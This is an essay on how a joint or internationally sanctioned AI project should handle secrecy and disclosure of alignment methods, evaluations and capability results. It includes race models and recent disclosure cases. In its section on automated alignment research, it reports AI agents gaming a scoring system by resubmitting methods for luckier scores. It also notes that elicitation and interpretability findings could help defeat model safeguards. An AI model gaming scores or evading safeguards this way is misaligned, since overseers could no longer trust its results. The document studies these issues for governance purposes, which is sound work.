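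Companies such as OpenAI let researchers use a model but not examine it. According to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, LAION argues that open models would enrich academic research and improve transparency. To address the dangers, LAION proposes transparent, open-source safety laboratories attached to the facility, which would follow regulations set by democratic institutions.

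Open weights would let a small country study the model, adapt it to its own language and keep using it even if the project's governors turned hostile, which no API can offer. A criminal gang would get the same freedom. Democratic institutions could regulate the facility before a release, but they could not recall the model afterwards. Open weights would also leave power unequal, because a company with 100,000 chips could run about a thousand times as many copies as a university with 100.

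### What the proposals leave out

The table compares what seven of these proposals would disclose. In the table, the European CERN for AI refers to the two-tier plan, and the global CERN for AI refers to Brundage's. If a proposal has a general rule about research, the table applies it to both alignment methods and capability results, but not to the safety tests of a particular model.

| Proposal | Alignment methods | Evaluations | Capability results | Weights | Who decides |
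|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Vetting before release, even to members' researchers | Not stated | Same vetting | Kept in a secure facility | Not stated |
| European CERN for AI | Mostly lower tier | Warnings to bodies that can act | Upper tier for algorithmic improvements | Upper tier above a risk threshold | Member countries, with expert advice |
| Bridge-power partnership | Possible sharing among members | Not stated | Possible sharing among members | Licensed, central or open | Founding members |
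| Intelsat for AGI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Release by two-thirds vote | Member countries, by share |
| Global CERN for AI | Joint work, with some outside researchers | Not stated | Insights divided among groups, some released | SL5, with weaker models perhaps open later | Left open, with wider approval for bigger decisions |
| US-led allied partnership | Strict security for technical insights | Redacted results for rivals | Strict security for technical insights | API, or copies for licensed bodies | Mainly the US government |
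| Open-source facility | Open-source safety laboratories | Transparent safety laboratories | Anyone can test the models | Open | Democratic institutions regulate safety work |

Seven of the 35 entries are "not stated", and four of those concern evaluations. This omission is a problem because outsiders judging whether a project was safe would probably ask for its test results first. Forethought's draft treaty defines a safe model partly as one that has gone through extensive testing, but it gives nobody outside the project a right to see the tests. Brundage proposes having companies test one another's models and discussing acceptable levels of risk in public, but he sets no rule for releasing the test results.

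The count overstates how much the proposals commit to. It includes "possible sharing among members", which promises nothing, and vetting, which could mean a week's delay or permanent secrecy. By contrast, every proposal addresses weights, perhaps because stolen weights are the easiest danger to picture. Only the open-source facility comes close to CERN's duty to publish, although several of the others use CERN's name.

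Most of these documents are early sketches that also had to cover money, membership and hardware. But a government that joined a project based on one of them would not know whether it could read the project's safety tests.

### Sorting research before anyone knows its dangers

Two tiers work well when people can identify the danger. For example, if tests show that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, the laboratory moves the model to the upper tier. Research is harder to sort, because its dangers may appear only after other people have used it.

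The technique of scoring every step of a model's reasoning could easily end up in the wrong tier. It might begin as an attempt to make a small model more honest. Because a small model cannot do much harm, the work crosses no risk threshold and goes in the lower tier, where partner companies can follow it. Six months later, another team tries the technique on a large model, which becomes much better at planning cyberattacks. The laboratory can move the files to the upper tier, but the partners already know the technique. Putting a harmless result in the upper tier by mistake is easier to fix, since the laboratory can release it later.

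The European plan's rules also conflict for some work. A cheaper training method is an algorithmic improvement, so it needs SL3 protection. But Juijn and colleagues would let research on smaller models and "novel research directions" continue in the lower tier even after the best models had become dangerous. Scientists usually try a new training method on a small model first, so the same experiment could belong in either tier. The dangers of novel research are also the hardest to predict.

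The report puts interpretability research in the lower tier, but it also says that further progress will take large amounts of computing power, and researchers will often want to study the most capable models. They need access to a restricted model's weights to look inside it, so they have to do that work in the upper tier. Their findings may be harmless, or they may show how to change the model. The report mentions using interpretability to steer a model towards honesty, and the same knowledge might help someone switch off its safeguards. The laboratory would have to judge each finding separately, whatever its field.

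Suppose the laboratory appoints reviewers to decide which results to withhold. It produces 1,000 results a year, of which 10 are dangerous. The reviewers catch 8 of the 10 and wrongly withhold a tenth of the harmless ones, or 99. The upper tier then receives 107 results, only 8 of them dangerous, while 2 dangerous results go out through the lower tier. Stricter reviewers might catch 9 but withhold 30% of the harmless results, or 297. Catching one more dangerous result would then mean withholding 198 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the dangerous result could help somebody start a pandemic, but not if it slightly improved a common hacking tool. The reviewers would not know their own error rates, because nobody could say for certain which of the published results were dangerous.

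The laboratory could instead start every result in the upper tier and release it after, say, 90 days unless reviewers objected. In the meantime, another team would try it on a larger model. This would probably have caught the step-scoring technique. But the policy would use up scarce chips and keep universities out of the early work, when their criticism helps most. It could also miss a danger that appeared only in models larger than any the laboratory had, or only when someone combined the result with another paper.

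MAGIC's rule of vetting everything is a stricter version of the same idea and has the same weakness, because vetters can look only for dangers they can imagine or test. Brundage's method of dividing insights among groups doesn't require anyone to predict which insights are dangerous. It limits what one person can leak, though one person could still leak all of a short trick that works by itself. It also doesn't help the project decide what to publish.

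The laboratory could sort some projects before the research starts by asking what a reader could do with the result if the work succeeded. A study of bias in hiring would pass this test, and an attempt to halve the cost of training would go straight to the upper tier. But the step-scoring technique, whose inventors only wanted a more honest model, would also have passed, so the laboratory would need a second check when the research is finished.

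Even with both checks, some dangerous results would probably get out through the lower tier. Scientists there should be able to report a danger they notice late, and RAID would be a natural place to receive the report. Its warnings would help more with a flaw in hospital software, though, than with a better way to train models.

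## Whether a sole sanctioned project should share its alignment methods

A sole sanctioned project might keep all its alignment methods secret in the hope of not having to decide which results, like the step-scoring technique, to publish. Nobody else would be allowed to build a frontier model, so it is hard to see who else would need methods for aligning one.

### Who would use the methods

Many developers could still train AI lawfully under the ban. Even MAGIC, the strictest of the published plans, would forbid only training runs above a computation limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10^24 operations. A variant would require government oversight for runs above a lower threshold and ban only those above a higher one. Companies below the limit could keep selling models that flatter their users, invent facts or obey instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email.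 Hausenloy and colleagues also want a monitoring agency to ensure that "the best safety techniques are being followed", but developers cannot follow techniques that the project keeps secret.

Safety researchers outside the project would want the methods too. Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to work on basic problems, such as how models work internally and how to prove that a system will stay within set limits. Without the project's papers, they would probably spend some of their time rediscovering what the project had already found.

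Countries that never joined the treaty could still train frontier AI, and so could covert projects that violate it. The project may not want to help either group by sharing its alignment methods, but an accident with their AI could hurt people everywhere.

The ban might also fail. Suppose the treaty collapses after ten years and a dozen companies go back to training frontier models. Their chips would be far better than before the ban, but the alignment methods they knew would be ten years old. They would need the project's methods, and the project might no longer exist to provide them.

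### The case for publishing

The argument for publishing depends on three premises: someone outside the project will build dangerous AI, the project's methods would make a disaster with that AI less likely, and publishing the methods would add little to what the AI can do. If all three are true, publication lowers the total risk.

Whether anybody else will build dangerous AI depends on how well the ban works. If inspectors find nearly every hidden data centre, most readers of the project's papers will be lawful developers of smaller models, and there is less to gain from making those models safer. But even a good ban could miss a covert project with enough chips to train a dangerous model within a few years. At least a few others will therefore probably build dangerous AI, though fewer than would under today's rules, when anyone with enough money is allowed to train a frontier model.

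### Whether the methods would make others safer

A method reduces risk only if developers use it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes two obstacles to adoption, the difficulty of adding a technique to an existing training process and any loss of the model's general ability. The paper's own technique adds specially written text to the training data and needs no new algorithm, so a developer could adopt it easily. A method that slowed training by a third would attract fewer users, especially among covert projects with no spare chips. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research.

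If the sanctioned project published its alignment methods, a covert project would probably use some and ignore others. The covert project's leaders do not want an AI system that lies to them or ignores their orders, so they have a selfish reason to adopt any technique that prevents this. They have no such reason to adopt a technique that makes the system refuse to help with a cyberattack.

Outsiders who used the project's alignment methods would have AI that was less likely to escape human control but more useful for harming people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly involve this trade-off. An aligned system does what some group of people wants, and the group may want something terrible. Companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the authors point out that a model without enough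 training in helpfulness or honesty is arguably much less dangerous, because a criminal cannot rely on it. They also quote the inventors of constitutional AI, a technique in which an AI model instead of a person judges the answers used in training. The inventors acknowledged that their work makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

How much a published technique helps a wrongdoer depends on what access they have to a model. Someone who can only chat with a model through a website cannot retrain it or change its internal workings. A covert project with its own model can do both, so it could use almost anything the official project published.

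None of this means that researchers should stop working on alignment. *Position* (2026) warns that they are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, but it explicitly rejects a halt because poorly aligned models already hurt people and more autonomous ones could do much greater damage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some kinds of alignment could reduce the danger of losing control without making misuse more likely. One possibility is giving a system goals with built-in limits, so that it has less reason to seek power and is less useful to anyone who does. A joint project could publish such methods with less worry about misuse.

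Governments have helped rivals with safety before. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a comparison with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks because Americans were safer if nobody could fire a Soviet weapon without permission. But an alignment method, unlike these locks, may make the system it is applied to more capable. RAND therefore considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss risk-management procedures and incident reporting instead.

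Developers may also respond to a safety method by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model, built by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which competing developers trade safety for performance. A safety breakthrough shared with every developer makes AI of any given capability safer. Each developer can then build more capable AI at the same risk as before, and competition pushes it to do so. In some cases this extra risk-taking cancels the whole safety benefit. In rare cases total risk rises, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

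The result is different for a developer that is already building the most capable AI it can. It can't push further, so a safety method reduces its risk. A reckless covert project with too few chips may be in this position. If the model is right, publication would help most with reckless projects, provided they use the methods, and least with fairly careful developers, who had been holding back out of caution and might now build more capable AI.

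### How much capability the methods add

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known alignment method that turned out to have large commercial value. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI began applying the idea in 2017, partly as a step towards harder alignment problems, and it later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* cites it as hard to classify, because it was meant for alignment but enabled a profitable product that paid for more research on capabilities.

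Defenders of the work on human feedback say that other developers would have used the method sooner or later, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. They also attribute much of ChatGPT's success to how easy it was for ordinary people to try. Critics reply that few other companies had built anything similar when ChatGPT came out, so the method's inventors probably did speed up progress. Both sides could be partly right, because the method may have greatly increased what people would pay for models without adding much to what the models could do in principle. A sole sanctioned project would have less reason to worry about this commercial effect, because the ban would stop most companies from spending their new profits on frontier training.

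In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models also do better on safety benchmarks. They measured capability by combining each model's results on a dozen standard tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one score. Where capability and safety scores rose together, a company could build a more capable model and advertise it as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

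| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Unfair treatment of social groups (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Avoiding harmful or power-seeking acts in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | -50% |
| Not repeating a user's opinion back (sycophancy) | -67% |

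For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was about 68%. So the ethics benchmark correlated with general ability at least as strongly as a typical mathematics or reasoning test did. The negative figure for sycophancy means more capable models flattered their users more.

These correlations are across whole models, so they do not show what any particular method does. A joint project could still use them to decide which methods need a closer look. If a new method raises a model's TruthfulQA score, reviewers should suspect that it made the model more capable in general. They have less reason to suspect a method that reduces flattery, since greater capability alone would not have produced that improvement. Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the project would need to repeat the measurements on its own models. They also found it hard to predict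 which benchmarks would follow capability, which is a good reason to test each method instead of classifying it by name.

The MAGIC proposal's own example shows a more direct overlap between safety and capability. MAGIC's scientists might replace part of a large, opaque model with components that people can inspect, and find a way to get the same ability from a smaller opaque part. The result would be safer because less of the system would be opaque. But Hausenloy and colleagues warn that applying the same techniques to the largest existing models could make them much more capable.

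Suppose the technique lets an opaque model with 50 billion parameters do the work of one with 100 billion. The project uses it to halve the part of its model that it cannot inspect. A covert project could instead keep all 100 billion parameters and get the performance of a 200-billion-parameter model. Even a lawful developer could train up to the legal limit and get a model that previously required an illegal training run. MAGIC would have to lower the limit to compensate, and developers who had just bought computers for the old limit would object. AI 2040, a plan for a slowdown in AI development agreed between the United States and China, expects regulators to face similar choices about designs that are easier to interpret and also learn more from the same data.

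The premise that publication adds little capability is therefore true only for some methods. A dataset that discourages flattery probably adds little, but a new design for the whole model could add a great deal, even if its inventors cared only about safety.

### When extra projects cancel the benefit

Publication could also increase the number of people building dangerous AI. A government that had stayed out because it feared losing control of its own system might start building one once it could read how to keep control. A method that saved computing power would let smaller groups join in. The effect would then depend on how many new projects appeared as well as how much safer each project became.

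Suppose four outside projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. Now suppose the official project publishes its alignment methods, which halves each project's risk to 5% but raises the number of projects to ten. The chance of at least one disaster rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With about eight projects, publication would have left this chance about the same.

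| What happens | Outside projects | Chance of disaster from each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project publishes nothing | 4 | 10% | 34% |
| Publication halves the danger and attracts nobody | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Publication halves the danger and attracts six more projects | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Six more join, and all ten take more risks until the benefit is gone | 10 | 10% | 65% |
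| Six more join, but the methods are much better | 10 | 2% | 18% |

All of these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the quantities they stand for. The number of outside projects is how many covert groups and non-member countries manage to train AI powerful enough to cause a disaster. The chance for each is the probability, over a period such as ten years, that people lose control of that AI or use it for mass harm. The halving combines how well the methods work with how many projects use them, and it is especially easy to overestimate. If only two of the original four projects used the methods, and every newcomer did, the break-even would fall from eight projects to about six.

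Misuse also lowers the number of additional projects needed to cancel the benefit of sharing. Suppose each project's original 10% risk is made up of an 8% chance of losing control and a 2% chance of deliberate harm. The shared methods cut the chance of losing control to 3% but raise the chance of deliberate harm to 4%, because the AI now follows harmful orders more reliably. Each project's total risk falls from 10% to 7%, but an increase from four projects to six would still cancel the benefit.

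Under a well-enforced ban, several new projects seem unlikely to appear just because a method for making AI more honest was published. Each would need thousands of hidden chips, and the chip shortage would probably hold back more governments than the fear of losing control. A method that halves the computation needed is more worrying, because it lets a group start a project with half as many chips. Publishing is therefore most likely to attract new projects when a method adds capability, so the sanctioned project should review those methods most carefully before publishing them.

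### Methods that AI agents find in bulk

The project might soon have far more alignment methods than its staff could read. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten common failures, including deception, flattery and being tricked by users into helping with something harmful.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model with openly available weights. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research and proposed a method in a short paper. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agent shared its score with the others. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. They could not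 train on questions from the benchmarks or teach the small model to imitate a stronger one.

The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, which covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers were at a disadvantage because they had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

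An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents would cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips and the programs that supervised the agents. One researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

At these prices, a joint project would achieve little by keeping a fix for a common failure secret. Lawful developers or a covert project could have agents find another one for about the price of a laptop, and Chen and colleagues have released their code. But the low price also means that developers need the project's help with these failures less than they once did. They do need access to a capable agent, and under a strict ban the best agents might exist only inside the project. It could give outsiders structured access to its agents, which would help them find their own methods without showing them the project's.

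The agents depended on benchmarks, so they could not work on a failure that nobody knew how to test for. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may be new in the most advanced models, or so slight in weaker ones that nobody has bothered to build a test. A sole sanctioned project would be the only organisation with models advanced enough to show such failures, so its fixes for them would be the hardest for outsiders to rediscover. Developers of small models might not need these fixes yet, but companies returning to frontier training after the ban collapsed would need them badly.

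The agents produced 1,601 methods across all their runs. If a reviewer needed two hours to judge whether each one was too dangerous to publish, reviewing them all would take about 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reviewers could instead check only the best method for each failure, which would take 20 hours, and leave the rest in the archive.

They would also need different tests from the ones in the study. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but did not reject a method for making it better, since improvements suited their purposes. A reviewer deciding whether to publish also has to look for improvements, and in more worrying skills. A method that made models better at planning cyberattacks could have passed all three of the study's checks.

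Some of the methods may not work as well as they seem to. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these cases involved a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for its failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with mistakes that nobody catches. Automated research could look convincing, contain a serious error and leave everyone confident that a dangerous model was safe. If the project published such a method and fifty developers adopted it, they would all have the same hidden weakness, though some of them might discover it.

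In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had a slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The test covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that 2,400 examples can replace a company's whole alignment process, but it suggests that a covert project with a capable but misaligned model might not need a large team of specialists to make the model useful. If so, keeping the official project's methods secret would do less to slow the covert project.

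### Ways to release a method

The project could share a method without publishing it openly. It could license the method to anyone who accepts certain conditions, such as inspections or a promise not to use it for military purposes. It could give the method only to developers that have passed its security review. Or it could hand out a finished tool, such as a set of training examples, without explaining how its scientists produced it.

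| Form of release | What lawful developers get | What a covert project gets | If the ban fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The method, which they can adapt and improve | The same | Everyone already knows the method |
| Licensed | The method, with conditions | Probably the method, through a false application or a leak | Many developers know it |
| Vetted developers only | The method, if they pass | Nothing until somebody leaks it | A few developers know it |
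| Finished tool | A fix they cannot easily repair or adapt | Perhaps a copy of the tool | People have old tools that may not fit new models |

The project should openly release fixes for common failures if the fixes add little capability. Outsiders can easily find such fixes anyway, and *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that secrecy makes each laboratory repeat the others' work. AI 2040 adds that openness would let many more researchers work on alignment with the latest evidence, so the project might get better methods back. Some monitoring methods are an exception because they become much less useful once the people or models being monitored know how they work.

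Licences would be more useful under a sole sanctioned project than they are today, because the treaty would already provide inspectors. In MAGIC's version with two thresholds, for example, developers above the lower threshold would have to report their training runs and accept audits. Governments could add a condition to the same arrangement that a developer may train a larger model only if it uses the project's methods.

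Giving a method only to vetted developers delays a leak more than it prevents one. If 20 developers received it and each had a 5% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%. Restricting access may still be worthwhile for a method like MAGIC's smaller opaque models, since the delay would give governments time to lower the legal limit on training. AI companies already share some sensitive information only with each other. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement did not appear to cover methods for dealing with those threats, though developers would need those methods most.

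Vetting is harder when the developers belong to rival countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint research can advance a partner's capabilities, expose sensitive information, and give the partner opportunities to do harm. The project could reduce the last two dangers by sending rivals a finished method instead of inviting their scientists to help develop it.

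Sharing a finished tool reveals less than sharing the method behind it, but how much less depends on the tool. Anyone who received the 2,400 training examples could read them and probably work out the idea behind them. The project would reveal less if developers sent it their models and it returned corrected versions. Lawful developers might dislike this, because they would have to show the project their trade secrets and trust it not to add anything harmful. They would also have to resubmit a model whenever they changed it, and outsiders could not easily check what the project had done.

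Krakovna proposed something like the reverse in 2016, which was to publish the code that defines an AI system's intended goals and withhold the code that trains the system to pursue them. The public could then judge whether the goals were good. This would not help a developer whose model has been given good goals but ignores them.

The project should plan how to release the methods it keeps secret if the ban ends. It could leave sealed copies with institutions in several member countries, which would give them to developers if the treaty collapsed. The treaty would have to define a collapse, or one government could claim that the ban had failed in order to get the methods early. Developers would also need time to learn how to use the methods. If the first companies could start training frontier models within weeks, releasing the copies after a collapse might be too late, so the project would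 do better to start teaching vetted developers as soon as the ban showed signs of failing.

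## What evaluation and capability results reveal

A joint project that keeps its training methods secret still has to tell somebody how dangerous its models are. Most published proposals do not specify who would see the test results, perhaps because a report detailed enough to convince a regulator could also help a rival or a criminal. But the project can release some parts of an evaluation without the others.

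### The six layers

Suppose the project tests whether a new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Testers write 200 questions about things that go wrong in the laboratory, and put them to the model and to professional virologists. The evaluation then has six layers:

- The verdict is the conclusion, for instance that the model needs the strictest safeguards.
- The score is the number behind the verdict, such as 70% correct for the model and 40% for the virologists.
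- The procedure is how the testers ran the test, including who marked the answers and how many attempts the model had.
- The test questions are the 200 problems.
- The elicitation methods are the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out abilities the model would not otherwise show.
- The transcripts are the full record of what the model wrote.

| Layer | Use to a regulator | Use to a rival developer | Use to a misuser |
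|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Deciding whether to demand safeguards | Learning that the ability is possible | A reason to seek out the model |
| Score | Comparing models and following the trend | Measuring how far ahead or behind it is | A rough guide to which model is best |
| Procedure | Judging whether the test supports the verdict | Building a similar test | Very little |
| Test questions | Checking what the test measures and repeating it | Practice material for its own models | Perhaps a list of problems to solve |
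| Elicitation methods | Judging whether the testers tried hard enough | Getting more out of its own models | Getting more out of any model, perhaps despite its safeguards |
| Transcripts | Finding mistakes and cheating | Examples to train on | The dangerous answers |

An evaluation score means little without the test procedure. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. Both 20% and 89% are accurate scores for the same model, and a regulator who sees only one of them could badly misjudge the danger.

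Elicitation matters to a regulator because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. The project could report how hard its testers tried without describing what worked. For example, it might disclose that three engineers spent a month on elicitation and raised the score from 45% to 70%. A rival would learn that its own model may have hidden abilities too, but would have to work out for itself how to elicit them.

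Transcripts are harder to release separately, because each one contains a question, an answer and usually the prompt that produced it. If the project blacked out everything dangerous in an answer about growing viruses, readers might have too little to check. More detailed scores are also riskier. An overall score of 70% would hardly help a criminal, but separate scores for twenty laboratory steps would show where the model's advice is most reliable.

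### Reporting standards and withheld questions

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests often lack the information outsiders need to judge their quality. They proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories and wrote examples of good reporting. Developers can use the standard as a checklist before they publish.

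*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It notes that several developers already give selected outsiders, such as national AI safety institutes, many details that the public does not get. This lets those outsiders check the sensitive layers, but it limits criticism to a few institutions. Fuller public reports would let more experts suggest better tests.

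Researchers have withheld test questions for two reasons. One is to stop developers from training models on them, which is why *LAB-Bench* (2024), a test of biology research skills, keeps about a fifth of its questions private. If a model scored 90% on the public questions and 65% on equally hard private ones, it had probably seen the public ones before. The other reason is that some questions could spread dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains 3,668 public multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Li and colleagues chose questions that test knowledge close to the most hazardous material rather than the material itself, and they removed sensitive information before publishing.

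A joint project would need to record why it is keeping each test question secret. Once testers retire a test, nobody can spoil it by training a model on the questions, so the project can publish the harmless ones. A question that describes a step towards a weapon stays dangerous after the test is retired. The project could publish a safer substitute, as Li and colleagues did, but a high score on the substitute is weaker evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon, so the regulator would still need to see the original question.

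### How news of a rival's progress changes a race

Even an evaluation score that is useless to criminals could do harm if it made other developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

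A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping its precautions, so when µ is large, the race depends mainly on ability.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety teams would choose if each responded as well as it could to the others. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains seε/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

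If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks.

If everybody knows everything, safety depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader's safety level is higher than that, the second team will lower its own and overtake.

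For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in all three cases, but a real developer can't avoid knowing what its own models can do, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. Sharing raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and cutting precautions matters more than ability.

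These averages combine close and one-sided races, which carry very different risks. In the first row, a leader with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk of disaster. If both teams then learn that the rival's capability is 1.4, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If they learn instead that it is 0.5, the leader can take every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

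Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied this difference in a later model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), in which a lead makes victory more likely but not certain. They found that revealing capabilities discourages competitors who learn they are far apart, but makes the race more dangerous between those who learn they are close. Publication can therefore reduce the risk when one side is well ahead.

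A sole sanctioned project would probably be well ahead of any covert project, since it would have far more chips. Its published scores would then be more likely to discourage a covert project than to spur it on, unless they showed the official project had stalled. A commercial consortium with several lawful competitors close behind would have more reason to worry that its scores would spur them on.

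The 2013 model has no regulator to use published scores to stop a reckless team, so it includes the harm from information but omits one of the main benefits. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They favoured merging teams into joint projects. In their model, if e and µ are both 1 and everyone's capability is public, reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%.

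### What Anthropic revealed about Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it still publicly described the model's hacking ability. Everyone else had only that published evidence to judge the model by.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Outsiders without access to the model could therefore confirm only part of Anthropic's verdict.

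The difference may come from the evidence each claim needs. An exploit either breaks into a test system or fails, so a score can be fairly convincing. To judge whether a model is better at finding flaws in practice, an outsider would also want to know how many false alarms it raised, what the search cost, and whether existing tools would have found the same flaws. A joint project could publish most of those figures without describing any unrepaired flaws.

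The announcement also told rivals that a model could reach this level. But if the model was seven months ahead of the trend, other developers could expect to get there in about seven months without the hint. Keeping the result secret would have delayed them only a little, and it would have given the people who maintain other software less warning. The attacker-defender test favours publishing a verdict like this one, as long as the working exploits stay secret until the flaws are fixed.

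### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a set of pretraining scores with very few of the other layers. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale.

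In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers agree on limits for loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Abu-Fadel pointed out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026) that Pachocki did not say where the limits should be or who would check them.

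GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI's later models got below 0.8. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% to about 45% or more.

Within two days, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found from the figures that pretraining loss had begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against the models' dates and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the old rate and less than nine months at the new one.

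A regulator would want to know this, and no single score could have revealed it. But the sevenfold speedup was in prediction, not necessarily in AI progress as a whole. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

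The same problem affects Pachocki's proposed limits. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among reasoning models with public weights, models with the same loss still improved 52% as fast as the best models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov did not assume, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most.

It is also unclear why loss began to fall faster. One explanation is that AI systems now help with the research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argued for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of human research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the graph. Thezvi doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had conceded its test data were limited.

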